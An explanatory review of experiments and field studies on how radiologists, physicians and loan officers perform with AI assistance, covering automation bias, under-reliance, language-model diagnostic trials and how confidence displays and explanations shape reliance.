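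The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect to those in the BI-RADS experiment. On 14 healthy women's mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms, on which the AI had marked three spots with suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the AI but only two did with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

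The readers always used the AI in the second round, so something else that changed between rounds may explain why they called back fewer women, both with and without cancer. A second group that read the cases twice without the AI would have shown whether this happened. The researchers had also chosen the cases so that the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, so the drop in sensitivity applies to the cancers an AI misses, not to screening as a whole.

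Taib's team recommends setting the AI's threshold so that it misses few cancers, since readers may be able to dismiss the extra false alarms. That is reasonable for experienced readers, but the evidence for others is less encouraging. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 23% of scans unremarkable, down from 63%. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. With only 30 readings per group, the exact figures are uncertain. Additional marks also take time. The median British reader took 25 seconds on a case without marks and 34 seconds on one with four or more.

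Other recent experiments found that AI helped. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists were more accurate with the AI and spent more time looking at suspicious areas. Hall (2025) reports in *Mammography Study* that 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms and their AUC was 4% higher with the AI, although sensitivity and specificity did not differ. Pesapane describes another study, published a week after the British one, in which AI brought general radiologists closer to breast specialists in finding cancer. He thinks the two results differ because of who was reading with the AI, but the choice of cases could also explain the difference. A study of cancers that the AI missed can find a large loss even if the same AI helps with most other cancers.

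### Too much and too little reliance in one profession

Five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand warn against both automation bias and under-reliance in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. A radiologist who can't tell when the AI is wrong will show both, accepting some of its wrong readings and rejecting some of its correct ones. The chest X-ray experiment, which included cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, found that radiologists gave it too little weight overall. The figures of 19.8% and 39% come only from cases in which the AI was wrong, where giving it any weight does harm.

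The AI's advice also took a different form in the two sets of experiments. In one, radiologists saw a probability, such as 35%, and had to decide what it meant. In the other, they saw a suggested BI-RADS category, which they could accept without further thought because they had to answer in that form anyway. Seeing ten correct suggestions in a row also gives radiologists more reason to trust the AI than reading a description of its average accuracy.

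The AI also affects radiologists differently. In the chest X-ray experiment, 48% of them became more accurate with it, as one would expect if the average effect was close to zero. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, examined these differences for 140 of the radiologists and 15 findings. They measured error as the distance between the radiologist's probability and the specialists', on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI reduced one radiologist's average error by 1.4 points and increased another's by 1.3. These changes are substantial, since the radiologists' average error without the AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. When radiologists judged whether an X-ray was abnormal in general, the effects ranged from a 5.6-point reduction in error to an 8.9-point increase.

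Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not help predict which radiologists would benefit from an AI's reading. Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more either. Many earlier comparisons suggested that they do, but chance may explain some of those results. A radiologist who happens to read a few cases badly without the AI will look weak, and will probably read them better the second time even if the AI is useless. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and improvement on the same cases, weaker radiologists seemed to gain a lot, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases.

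The AI's own error on a case was a better predictor:

| AI's error on the case (points) | Change in the radiologist's accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Under 20 | +0.7 |
| 20 to 40 | −1.5 |
| 40 to 60 | −3.6 |
| 60 to 80 | −6.6 |
| Over 80 | −16.8 |

The first row covers the most readings, about 176,000, while the last covers only 371. In an overall average, small gains on many patients can therefore outweigh large losses on a few.

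Yu and colleagues also found that overestimates did more harm than underestimates of the same size. The British mammography readers, by contrast, did worse when the AI missed a cancer and better when it raised a false alarm. The two experiments used different kinds of image and different measures of error, and Yu and colleagues caution that their result does not show how radiologists reason. A hospital should not assume that either pattern will hold for its own AI.

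*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the data for all 227 radiologists and the same 15 findings. It counted an answer as correct if the radiologist's and the specialists' probabilities were on the same side of 50%. Average accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it, so the gain is small by this measure too.

Unlike Yu's team, Martin could partly predict who would gain. He measured each radiologist's accuracy and their calibration, which is the gap between accuracy and average confidence. Radiologists gained more if they had a smaller gap than equally accurate colleagues, or if they were less accurate than colleagues with the same gap. For a typical difference between radiologists (one standard deviation), the extra gain was 0.5 and 0.7 points respectively, roughly as large as the average gain.

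This makes sense because a radiologist who knows how often she is wrong can better judge when to listen to the AI. But the evidence is not yet strong. When Martin repeated the analysis on a list of 140 radiologists that probably matches Yu's sample, neither relationship was statistically significant. The relationship with confidence also weakened when measured in some other ways. A hospital could use these two traits to decide whom to train first, but it would still have to measure how each radiologist performs with the AI.

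### Overruling the AI in hospital practice

Reader experiments last a few hours or weeks, and no patient's treatment depends on the answers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed radiologists at a large American hospital system that introduced an AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, between 2019 and 2022. The data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert with an image of the suspicious area.

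Radiologists agreed with the AI in 97% of the scans where it found no clot and 84% of those where it flagged one. They rejected 30% of its flags in the first year but only 12% by the second. After years of use, some radiologists still rejected about half of the flags and others almost none.

The fall from 30% to 12% may have happened because radiologists learned that the AI was usually right, or because they grew used to accepting its flags. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which, because they measured agreement, not accuracy. Patients' death rates stayed about the same after the AI was introduced, but death rates are too crude a measure to settle the question.

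The right rejection rate depends on how many flags are false. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a pooled sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 86% for AI systems of this kind. If 15 of every 100 scanned patients had a clot, such a system would correctly flag about 13 of them and wrongly flag about 12 of the other patients. Radiologists should then reject nearly half of the flags, and a rejection rate of 12% would be a sign of serious over-reliance. If the hospital's system is much more accurate than that, the radiologists who reject half of its flags are rejecting too many.

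Later scans of the same patients offer some evidence about who was right, but only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days. Where the radiologist had originally diagnosed a clot that the AI did not detect, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot on 54% of the later scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. To find out, the hospital would have to ask independent specialists to reread a sample of the original scans, including some on which the radiologist and the AI had agreed, without seeing either earlier reading.

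## Diagnosis with language models: why doctors often fall short of the AI they use

An early randomised trial found almost no benefit when doctors used a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to help with diagnosis. One might expect doctors to judge its advice more easily than that of an AI for chest X-rays, which gives a radiologist a probability and leaves her to guess the reasons. A large language model can read a patient's whole history, list possible diagnoses with reasons for each, and answer the doctor's questions.

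### GPT-4 with and without a doctor

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. About half were residents, who are still in specialist training. The researchers randomly chose 25 doctors to use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Both groups could also use ordinary resources such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. The cases described real patients but had never been published, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

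For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps, such as further tests. Physicians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. The median score was 74% for doctors without GPT-4 and 76% for doctors with it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8.

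The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, three times each, using a prompt they had refined beforehand. Its median score was 92%. A doctor who had pasted each case into GPT-4 with that prompt and copied out the answer would have gained far more than the doctors who used the model as they saw fit.

GPT-4's score of 92% mostly measures the reasoning it wrote down, not how often it found the right diagnosis. Of the 19 points available for a case, 15 are for a plausible list of diagnoses and the evidence for and against them, and only four are for the final diagnosis and the next steps. GPT-4 can write out the list and the evidence in seconds, while a doctor who spends about nine minutes on a case may not bother to type a finding that seems obvious. Some of the gap may therefore come from how thoroughly each wrote up the case. On the final diagnosis alone, the odds of a correct answer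 were 1.4 times as high for doctors with GPT-4 as for doctors without it, but the confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 2.8, so the trial was too small to show whether GPT-4 helped them get the diagnosis right.

### Why the doctors gained so little

One possible cause is that doctors used GPT-4 like a search engine. A doctor who types "causes of joint pain and rash" gets a general list, but if she had entered the full case, the model could have weighed every laboratory result. Another possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stick to a first idea. A doctor who already suspects lupus may ask only about lupus. Doctors may also fail to recognise the correct diagnosis when the model gives it, perhaps because they know too little about the disease. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that Goh and colleagues did not test any of these explanations.

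Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025), in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, later tested part of the first explanation. They used chat logs from 95 of the cases, and from 158 in a similar trial about treatment, to record how much of each case the doctor had given GPT-4. Doctors pasted in the whole text, pasted parts of it, summarised it or typed short queries. No approach led to higher scores than the others. If the main problem had been that GPT-4 lacked information, the doctors who pasted in everything should have come closer to the 92% it scored alone.

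This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest form of the search-engine explanation. But doctors chose their own approach, so those who pasted in the whole case may have been those who found the case hardest. Siden and colleagues also could not classify how the doctors worded their instructions, so a better prompt might still have helped.

Their interviews with 22 physicians lend some support to anchoring. One physician wanted to check an answer he or she already had in mind, and "not have a computer give me a diagnosis initially". Another had tried both summarising and pasting, and noticed that the chatbot picked up details the summary had left out. A doctor who summarises a case leaves out whatever seems irrelevant to her first impression, so the model may never receive the fact that would have corrected that impression.

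### A workflow that compares two opinions

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to solve these problems by changing how doctors and GPT-4 work together. They gave the model a long set of standing instructions rather than retraining it. The doctor and the model each analyse the case. The model then produces a table of where they agree and disagree, with a critique of each diagnosis, which the doctor can discuss with the model before giving a final answer. Of the 70 doctors in the trial, 27 saw the model's analysis before giving their own, and 43 answered first.

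This trial used the same cases and scoring as Goh's. Doctors averaged 75% without AI, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first. The AI alone averaged 87%. The published abstract gives 90%, but that appears to be the median. The AI's lead over the assisted doctors was not statistically significant, but with only 30 answers from the AI alone, the trial could easily have missed a small difference.

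Everett and colleagues credit the new workflow with the improvement, since neither the doctors' starting score nor the AI's own score differed much from the earlier trial. They may be right, but 39% of the doctors in the second trial used such chatbots at least weekly, compared with 16% in the first. The 75% comes from the first answers of the 43 doctors who then consulted the AI, so some of their later improvement may reflect a second look at the case. A second look cannot explain the 85%, because the doctors in that group answered only once.

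The benefit varied by case. Among the doctors who answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The gains were also larger than the losses, with eight cases improving by the full four points and only one losing as much as two points. A hospital would still want to know what happened in the 12 cases where the score fell, since a doctor who gives up a correct diagnosis can harm a patient.

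The trial also found that the AI anchored on doctors' answers. When doctors answered first, they pasted their answers in with the case, and the model was instructed to disregard them while forming its own opinion. Yet in 14 of a sample of 29 such cases, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses, compared with one of 29 cases where the AI had gone first. A doctor who sees her own diagnoses repeated may take this as confirmation, although the model has partly copied them. Hospitals can prevent this by having the software analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, even if the doctor sees the analysis only afterwards.

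### Doctors trained to use AI

Training, which many hospitals hope will close the rest of the gap, did not do so in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. After a course on AI that included language models, 58 doctors in Pakistan worked on up to six cases each. Those with access to a model averaged 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources averaged 42.6%. The model alone scored about 83%, 11.5 points more than the doctors who used it.

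The table compares this trial with the two American ones. The first row gives medians and the others give averages.

| | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 used freely | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| New workflow, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| New workflow, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| AI-trained doctors in Pakistan | 43% | 71% | 83% | 71% |

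The Pakistani result is impressive, but it does not show that the training worked, because both groups had taken the course. Testing that would have required giving the model to some untrained doctors too. The Pakistani doctors without AI also scored far below their American counterparts, so good advice could help them more.

Training did not reliably protect doctors from bad AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including practice in judging AI output critically. Each doctor received six cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

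Doctors given error-free recommendations had an average overall score of 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those given recommendations with planted errors. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14 and 18 points. These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors did not lower scores in the other three, the loss in the affected cases was twice as large, at about 28 points for the overall score and 37 for the diagnosis.

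Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to automation bias, but the design cannot fully separate this bias from the lack of correct advice. A doctor who ignores a wrong recommendation will also tend to score lower than a colleague who received a correct one, because she has had no help. On the assumption above, doctors scored about 57% in the cases with wrong advice, while the doctors without AI in the earlier Pakistani trial scored only 43%. The earlier cases may have been harder, so this does not show that the wrong advice was harmless. A third group without AI would have shown how much of the loss came from following the wrong advice.

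### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

The systems in these trials were general-purpose chatbots, whereas Prof. Valmed is a language model built for medicine and cleared for sale in the European Union as a diagnostic aid. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), Knitza and colleagues tested it with 82 doctors in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists. The doctors diagnosed three patients from published case reports, all with uncommon inflammatory diseases.

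| | Doctors without Prof. Valmed | Doctors with Prof. Valmed | Prof. Valmed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Correct diagnosis among the first three | 39.2% | 49.2% | 47.6% |
| Average time per case | 206 seconds | 94 seconds | |

Neither difference in accuracy between the two groups of doctors is statistically significant. Since the system was no better than the doctors at picking the right diagnosis, they had little to gain by following it. The system may have helped them think of more possibilities, but a larger trial would have to confirm that. It did save time, and if doctors are as accurate with it as without it in less than half the time, a hospital could reasonably consider it worth having.

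Doctors in the Prof. Valmed group gained more confidence than accuracy when they used the system. In their initial diagnoses without it, they were right in 22% of cases and 39% confident on average. With it, they were right in 33% and 57% confident. This is a reason for caution, because a doctor who is too sure of a diagnosis may not order the test that would disprove it. Knitza and colleagues also found signs of substantial over-reliance, while under-reliance was uncommon.

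Doctors improved from 22% to 33% after consulting the AI, but doctors who used their ordinary resources reached 35%. A hospital that only compared its doctors' answers before and after they consulted the AI would therefore credit it with a gain that a search engine and a textbook could have provided.

*Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result in the same specialty. Students with a language model were more accurate than both students using conventional resources and the model alone, so they achieved complementary team performance. They averaged 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for the other students. Perhaps they used the model to examine each case more closely, whereas Prof. Valmed's users simply accepted its answer, but the two trials differ in too many other ways to be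 sure.

### The average gain

Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians. Doctors with a language model did better than doctors without one by a Hedges' *g* of 0.20 (interval 0.12 to 0.29). That is a gain of roughly three points if scores have a standard deviation of about 16 points, as Goh and colleagues expected when they planned their trial. The effect is about a third of the average benefit to people in the general meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues.

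Tretow and colleagues compared assisted doctors only with unassisted ones. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also looked at studies that tested the AI alone. They found that teams did not consistently beat the AI.

Both averages poorly predict what a particular hospital can expect. In the review by Wang and colleagues, combined scores for diagnosis and treatment rose by 4.9 points with AI, but this figure comes from only two studies. The true effect in another study would probably lie between a loss of 32 points and a gain of 41 (the prediction interval). Both reviews also cover studies only up to June 2025, so they leave out the experiment with planted errors and the Prof. Valmed trial.

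### When the AI has the last word

In all of these trials the doctor gave the final answer. In *Physician input improves generative artificial intelligence models' diagnostic performance*, Lam and colleagues (2025) also tested the reverse, where the model answers after seeing the doctor's diagnoses. They gave 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital to five language models and asked resident physicians to list their own diagnoses for the same cases. The best model was o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering. The residents' diagnoses improved after they saw o1's list, which fits the other evidence for augmentation.

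The models also improved when they received the residents' lists. They named the correct diagnosis first more often, and missed it less often, when given the combined lists of several residents. This is the clearest sign in this group of studies that doctors know something the models can use. It also suggests that some of that knowledge goes unused when a doctor has to decide which parts of the AI's answer to accept.

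A single resident's list was less useful, and sometimes made a model's answer worse. Everett and colleagues found something similar when GPT-4 copied the diagnoses of the doctor who had consulted it. Several lists help because only one of the doctors has to think of a rare disease. If five residents each had a 40% chance of listing the right diagnosis and erred independently, at least one would list it in 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, of cases. Residents with similar training tend to overlook the same diseases, so the real figure would be lower. The model also has to recognise the right diagnosis among the wrong ones. Other researchers have pooled the separate diagnoses of many doctors and several models, and the mixed groups did better than doctors or models alone.

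Lam and colleagues tested residents, not senior specialists, on only 35 cases. A hospital would also need several doctors for each patient, which it could justify only for the most difficult cases.

### AI alone in late 2026

Most of these trials used models that are now several generations old. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* pooled 83 studies from that period, in which GPT-4 was the model tested most often, and found that generative AI had an average accuracy of 52.1%. Non-expert physicians were about as accurate, but experts scored nearly 16 percentage points higher, so hospitals then had an obvious reason to keep an expert in charge.

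In October 2026 *Science* published a test of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The system works step by step, asking for information and ordering tests before it settles on a diagnosis, whereas GPT-4 in Goh's trial received the whole case at once. To choose the next step, MAI-DxO has a language model play a panel of doctors with different roles, as Revell (2026) also describes in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*.

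The system also estimates what each further test would cost. In an earlier version of the research, OpenAI's o3 model alone diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly and spent $7,850 per case on tests. MAI-DxO reached 79.9% for $2,397, and 85.5% for $7,184 with a more expensive setting. This comparison is more demanding than the older trials, which left out choosing tests, a large part of a doctor's work. But it is still a simulation, and International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) stresses that the evaluation used two collections of cases and no real consultations.

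The published comparison is between the AI and doctors who did not use it. A simple calculation suggests that a generalist would find it hard to improve on such a system. Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 complex cases and the doctor in 40. The best case for the team is that the doctor is right in all 20 cases that the AI gets wrong, which leaves 60 cases where only the AI is right. To beat the AI, the doctor must then choose the right answer in more than 60 of these 80 cases, or 75%. If their errors were independent, the AI alone would be right in 48 cases and the doctor alone in eight, so the doctor would have to choose correctly in more than 48 of those 56 cases, or about 86%.

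Recognising a diagnosis can be easier than thinking of it, so a generalist who would never have thought of a rare disease may still see that it fits once the AI suggests it. She will therefore accept much of the AI's good advice. To beat the AI, though, she also has to notice when an equally convincing diagnosis is wrong.

### What a written case leaves out

Before a case is written up, a clinician has already done much of the doctor's work by talking to the patient, examining them, ordering tests and deciding which findings to mention. Goh and colleagues replaced telltale medical terms with plain descriptions, so that "livedo reticularis" became a purple and red lacy rash. This made the cases depend less on vocabulary, but the model still received an accurate description of a rash that a doctor at the bedside would have had to notice. Everett and colleagues add that language models have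 probably been trained on many texts in the same format, which may give them an advantage over doctors that they would not have with real patients.

Models also misread cases. In Everett's trial, GPT-4 attributed a fever to a patient whose temperature was 37.6°C, and a doctor was able to correct it because the temperature was in the text. If the person who wrote the case had measured it wrongly or left it out, neither the doctor nor the model could have found the mistake without going back to the patient.

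Language models can now take a patient's history. Google's researchers had actors play patients in 159 scenarios and consult either a language model or a primary care physician by text chat. The model's first diagnosis was correct in 78% of scenarios and the physicians' in 66%. However, the physicians weren't used to working by text and couldn't examine anyone. They also couldn't pick up cues that a patient might give in person, such as a limp or hesitation over a question about alcohol.

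Researchers have begun to test teams in more realistic settings. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an AI made suggestions by voice while physicians were still questioning simulated patients, and the researchers again found signs of over-reliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* followed real patients, some of whom used a chatbot to prepare for a specialist visit. The researchers could not tell the notes that specialists wrote with the chatbot's help from those written without it, and they found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

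That result is reassuring about automation bias, because specialists who copied the chatbot's assessments would probably have left traces in their notes. But it gives no sign that the chatbot improved their diagnoses, since doctors who sensibly checked its suggestions could have written the same notes as doctors who ignored them.

Written cases also tend to stop at the diagnosis, although two patients with the same disease may need different treatment. A frail patient may prefer to avoid an operation that a younger one would accept. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) argues that doctors are still better at weighing such options. Several of the physicians whom Siden and colleagues interviewed found GPT-4's treatment advice too broad and felt it took too little account of the particular patient and hospital.

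Even so, GPT-4 seems to have helped more with treatment than with diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open questions about how to manage five patients, and those with GPT-4 scored roughly six points higher than those without it. Experts had agreed in advance on what a good answer should contain, so doctors earned points for remembering the relevant considerations. The trial did not test whether they found out what a patient wanted.

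## Choosing what the AI shows the decision maker

A hospital that has bought an AI still has to decide what its doctors will see. The screen can show a recommendation, a probability or a list of reasons, either before or after the doctor has formed an opinion. The display may partly explain why radiologists gave a probability too little weight but often accepted a wrong BI-RADS category. Changing the display is also far cheaper for a hospital than improving the AI.

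### A recommendation or a probability

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) found that loan specialists made worse decisions when the AI showed them a probability than when it showed a yes or no, even though a probability contains more information. The 149 specialists, based in the United States and with an average of 12 years' experience, judged real applications to the lender Home Credit. Each decided ten cases under each of five conditions and earned $0.10 for every correct decision, which meant approving an applicant who had repaid on time or refusing one who hadn't.

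| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 67.8% |
| Application and the AI's probability of repayment | 69.8% |
| Application and whether the probability was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Application and whether the probability was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Application and whether the probability was above 70% | 66.6% |

The full probability did not help significantly, but the message with the 50% threshold did. The specialists were also about 7% faster with the message than with the probability.

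Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant has a 60% chance of repaying, and the specialist estimates 30%. In this experiment the AI had every fact in the application, so the best decision was to follow it and approve. A specialist who averages the two estimates gets 45% and refuses. Now suppose the AI shows her only "above 50%", a message that covers this applicant and many safer ones. If the applicants it covers have an average chance of 80%, she averages that with her 30%, gets 55%, and approves. The vaguer message makes up for her tendency to give the AI too little weight.

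This works only if the threshold is the point where the AI's estimate alone would change the decision. With a 70% threshold, the same applicant falls below it, and the message sounds like a warning even though the lender should approve. The right threshold here was 50% because both kinds of error were equally bad for the specialists. A bank that breaks even at a 10% risk of default should instead tell its officers whether the chance of repayment is above 90%.

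Even with the best message, the specialists were about 8 percentage points less accurate than the AI alone, which was right in 82% of cases. The experiment also left out soft information, such as an officer's knowledge of an applicant's severance payment. An officer who knows this would want to know whether the AI put the applicant just below the threshold or far below it, which a yes-or-no message doesn't show. A bank whose officers often have such knowledge therefore has more reason to show them the probability than a bank whose officers only reread the form.

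The best display may also differ from person to person. Men gained nearly four times as much from the AI as women did, although the two groups were about equally accurate without it. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing a threshold for each specialist from their past decisions would raise accuracy by a further 2.5 points. That figure is a statistical model's prediction, so a bank would have to test it before relying on it.

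### Showing how sure the AI is

Many systems show a recommendation with the AI's confidence, the stated probability that the recommendation is right. This should help people decide which recommendations to check, if the confidence is well calibrated and people understand it.

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested both conditions with 50 people who had no training in diagnosing skin cancer. They looked at 15 images of skin lesions, three of which were cancers. For each image, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's and then gave a final answer. They were right 53% of the time alone and 67% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 80% of the time.

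The AI's original confidence averaged 88%, which overstated how often the AI was right. The researchers recalibrated it, lowering the average to 80%. One group of participants saw no confidence figure, a second saw the original percentage, a third saw the recalibrated percentage, and a fourth saw the recalibrated figure as a frequency. For example, if the AI was 72% confident that a lesion was benign, the fourth group read that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar lesions benign and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

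People in the frequency group were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when the AI was more confident. In the other groups, the AI's confidence made no detectable difference. But the frequency wording is rather confusing, because it describes an AI that gives different answers for equally suspicious lesions. A hospital could say more simply that, of 100 such lesions the AI calls benign, 72 are benign.

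However, the frequency format did not protect people from wrong advice. When a participant was right at first and the AI was wrong, the participant switched to the wrong answer in 12 of 21 cases in the frequency group and 8 of 18 in the group without a confidence figure. The numbers are too small to show a real difference between the formats. Two images account for most of the damage:

| Image | AI's answer and original confidence | People right before seeing it | People right afterwards |
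|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Benign, 94% | 86% | 46% |
| Benign lesion | Cancer, 82% | 74% | 32% |

Even someone who understood the confidence figure perfectly would have had little reason to doubt the AI on these images. The figure can help people spot ambiguous cases, where the AI's probability is close to 50%, but they need other evidence to catch a confident mistake.

### What explanations add to confidence

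Designers often hope that an explanation will provide this evidence. They expect that if the AI is wrong, its reasons will look wrong too, and the person can overrule it. Bansal and colleagues found that no team in the earlier studies had beaten its AI, and then ran experiments that tested this idea.

The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks. In two, the workers decided whether a review of a beer or a book was positive or negative. In the third, they answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was roughly as accurate as people, so that neither member could succeed just by following the other. For the reviews, they also paid a bonus for scores above 90%, which nobody could reach by copying an AI that was right 84% of the time.

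The simplest display showed the AI's recommendation and its confidence. With this display, teams beat both of their members in all three tasks. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI 84% and the team 89%.

Other groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, the software highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer. A second version highlighted words for both answers, and a third, adaptive version did so only when the AI's confidence was below about 89%. Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations that a person had written or selected. None of these teams did significantly better than the teams that saw only the confidence. On the beer reviews, for example, teams scored 88% when the software highlighted the words behind the AI's answer.

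This average again combines gains and losses. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions when the AI was wrong. In a review, the highlighted text supports the AI's answer whether or not that answer is correct. For example, a review might begin with praise and end by advising against the product. If the AI wrongly calls it positive and highlights the opening, a reader can find the praise convincing and stop before the end.

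People also rarely used explanations the way designers intend. When Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI, about 5% of those shown explanations said they checked its reasoning, while 9% said they used the highlights to read faster. Checking was especially rare on the logic questions, perhaps because the arguments were harder to verify. A researcher wrote those arguments, including persuasive ones for wrong answers, because no software at the time could write reasonable ones, though language models now write such arguments routinely.

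For the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes early and become more careful. This fits the bird experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which people with some skill of their own could use a warning about the AI's weaknesses.

The adaptive version made people agree with the AI less often when the AI's confidence was low, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Those cases were often hard, and a person who rejects the AI's answer still has to find a better one. The adaptive version also did nothing to reveal the AI's rare mistakes when its confidence was high, so people had to notice those themselves.

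Participants still liked good explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the adaptive explanations prepared by a person found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A hospital that asks its doctors which display they prefer may therefore choose one that doesn't improve their decisions.

Explanations did not help people judge loans more accurately either. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked 732 online workers to each estimate the default risk of 40 past loans. Bansal and colleagues include this experiment in their table of earlier studies. Participants read a profile with seven facts, such as income, credit score and interest rate. Most also saw the AI's estimate, and some of these saw which facts had raised or lowered it.

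Explanations were the only display that led people to follow the AI more closely on loans where its estimate was more accurate. But in a parallel experiment, where participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested or miss their trial, people who saw explanations followed the AI less closely when it was more accurate. Green and Chen tested five displays in two settings, so the one favourable result may be due to chance.

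### Explanations that an officer can check

Explanations seem to have helped far more at lenders that gave their staff something to check them against. Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information loan officers had about each applicant and whether the AI explained its recommendation. Some officers saw 12 common facts, such as income and payment history at other lenders. Others saw about 60 more, including online shopping, phone use and spending on gaming cards. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* gives these default rates:

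| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Officers before the company introduced AI | 12.8% |
| Officers alone, with the larger file | 10.6% |
| AI alone, with the larger file | 5.2% |
| Officers with the larger file and an AI that explained itself | 3.1% |

Officers improved on the AI only when they had both the larger file and the explanations. Either one alone was not enough.

These figures alone don't establish complementary team performance, because neither account gives approval rates and a lender can lower its default rate by refusing more people. Suppose an AI approves 500 of 1,000 applicants and 26 of them default, a rate of 5.2%. Loan officers then refuse 200 of those 500, including 183 who would have repaid, and nine of the remaining 300 default, a rate of 3%. If a good loan earns €1,000 and a bad one costs €9,000, the lender's profit falls from €240,000 to €210,000 despite the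 lower default rate.

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), a closely related field experiment, makes this explanation less likely. It also compared officers who had limited or rich information, with and without the AI's reasons, and found that teams beat both the officers alone and the AI alone. Lu said in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the teams refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones, and that the gains did not come from a shift in overall approval standards. Because the two papers share two authors and much of their design, they are weaker evidence than two independent studies. A lender that wants to repeat the result should record refusals and profit as well as defaults.

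In that second experiment, officers who could see the AI's reasons overruled it about as often as officers who could not, but they chose better cases to overrule. They were more likely to disagree when the AI's reasons seemed to conflict with each other or with the file, and those disagreements were more likely to improve the decision. Decisions got worse when officers overruled the AI too often. Differences in how officers and the AI judged loans led, by themselves, to more disagreement but not to better results.

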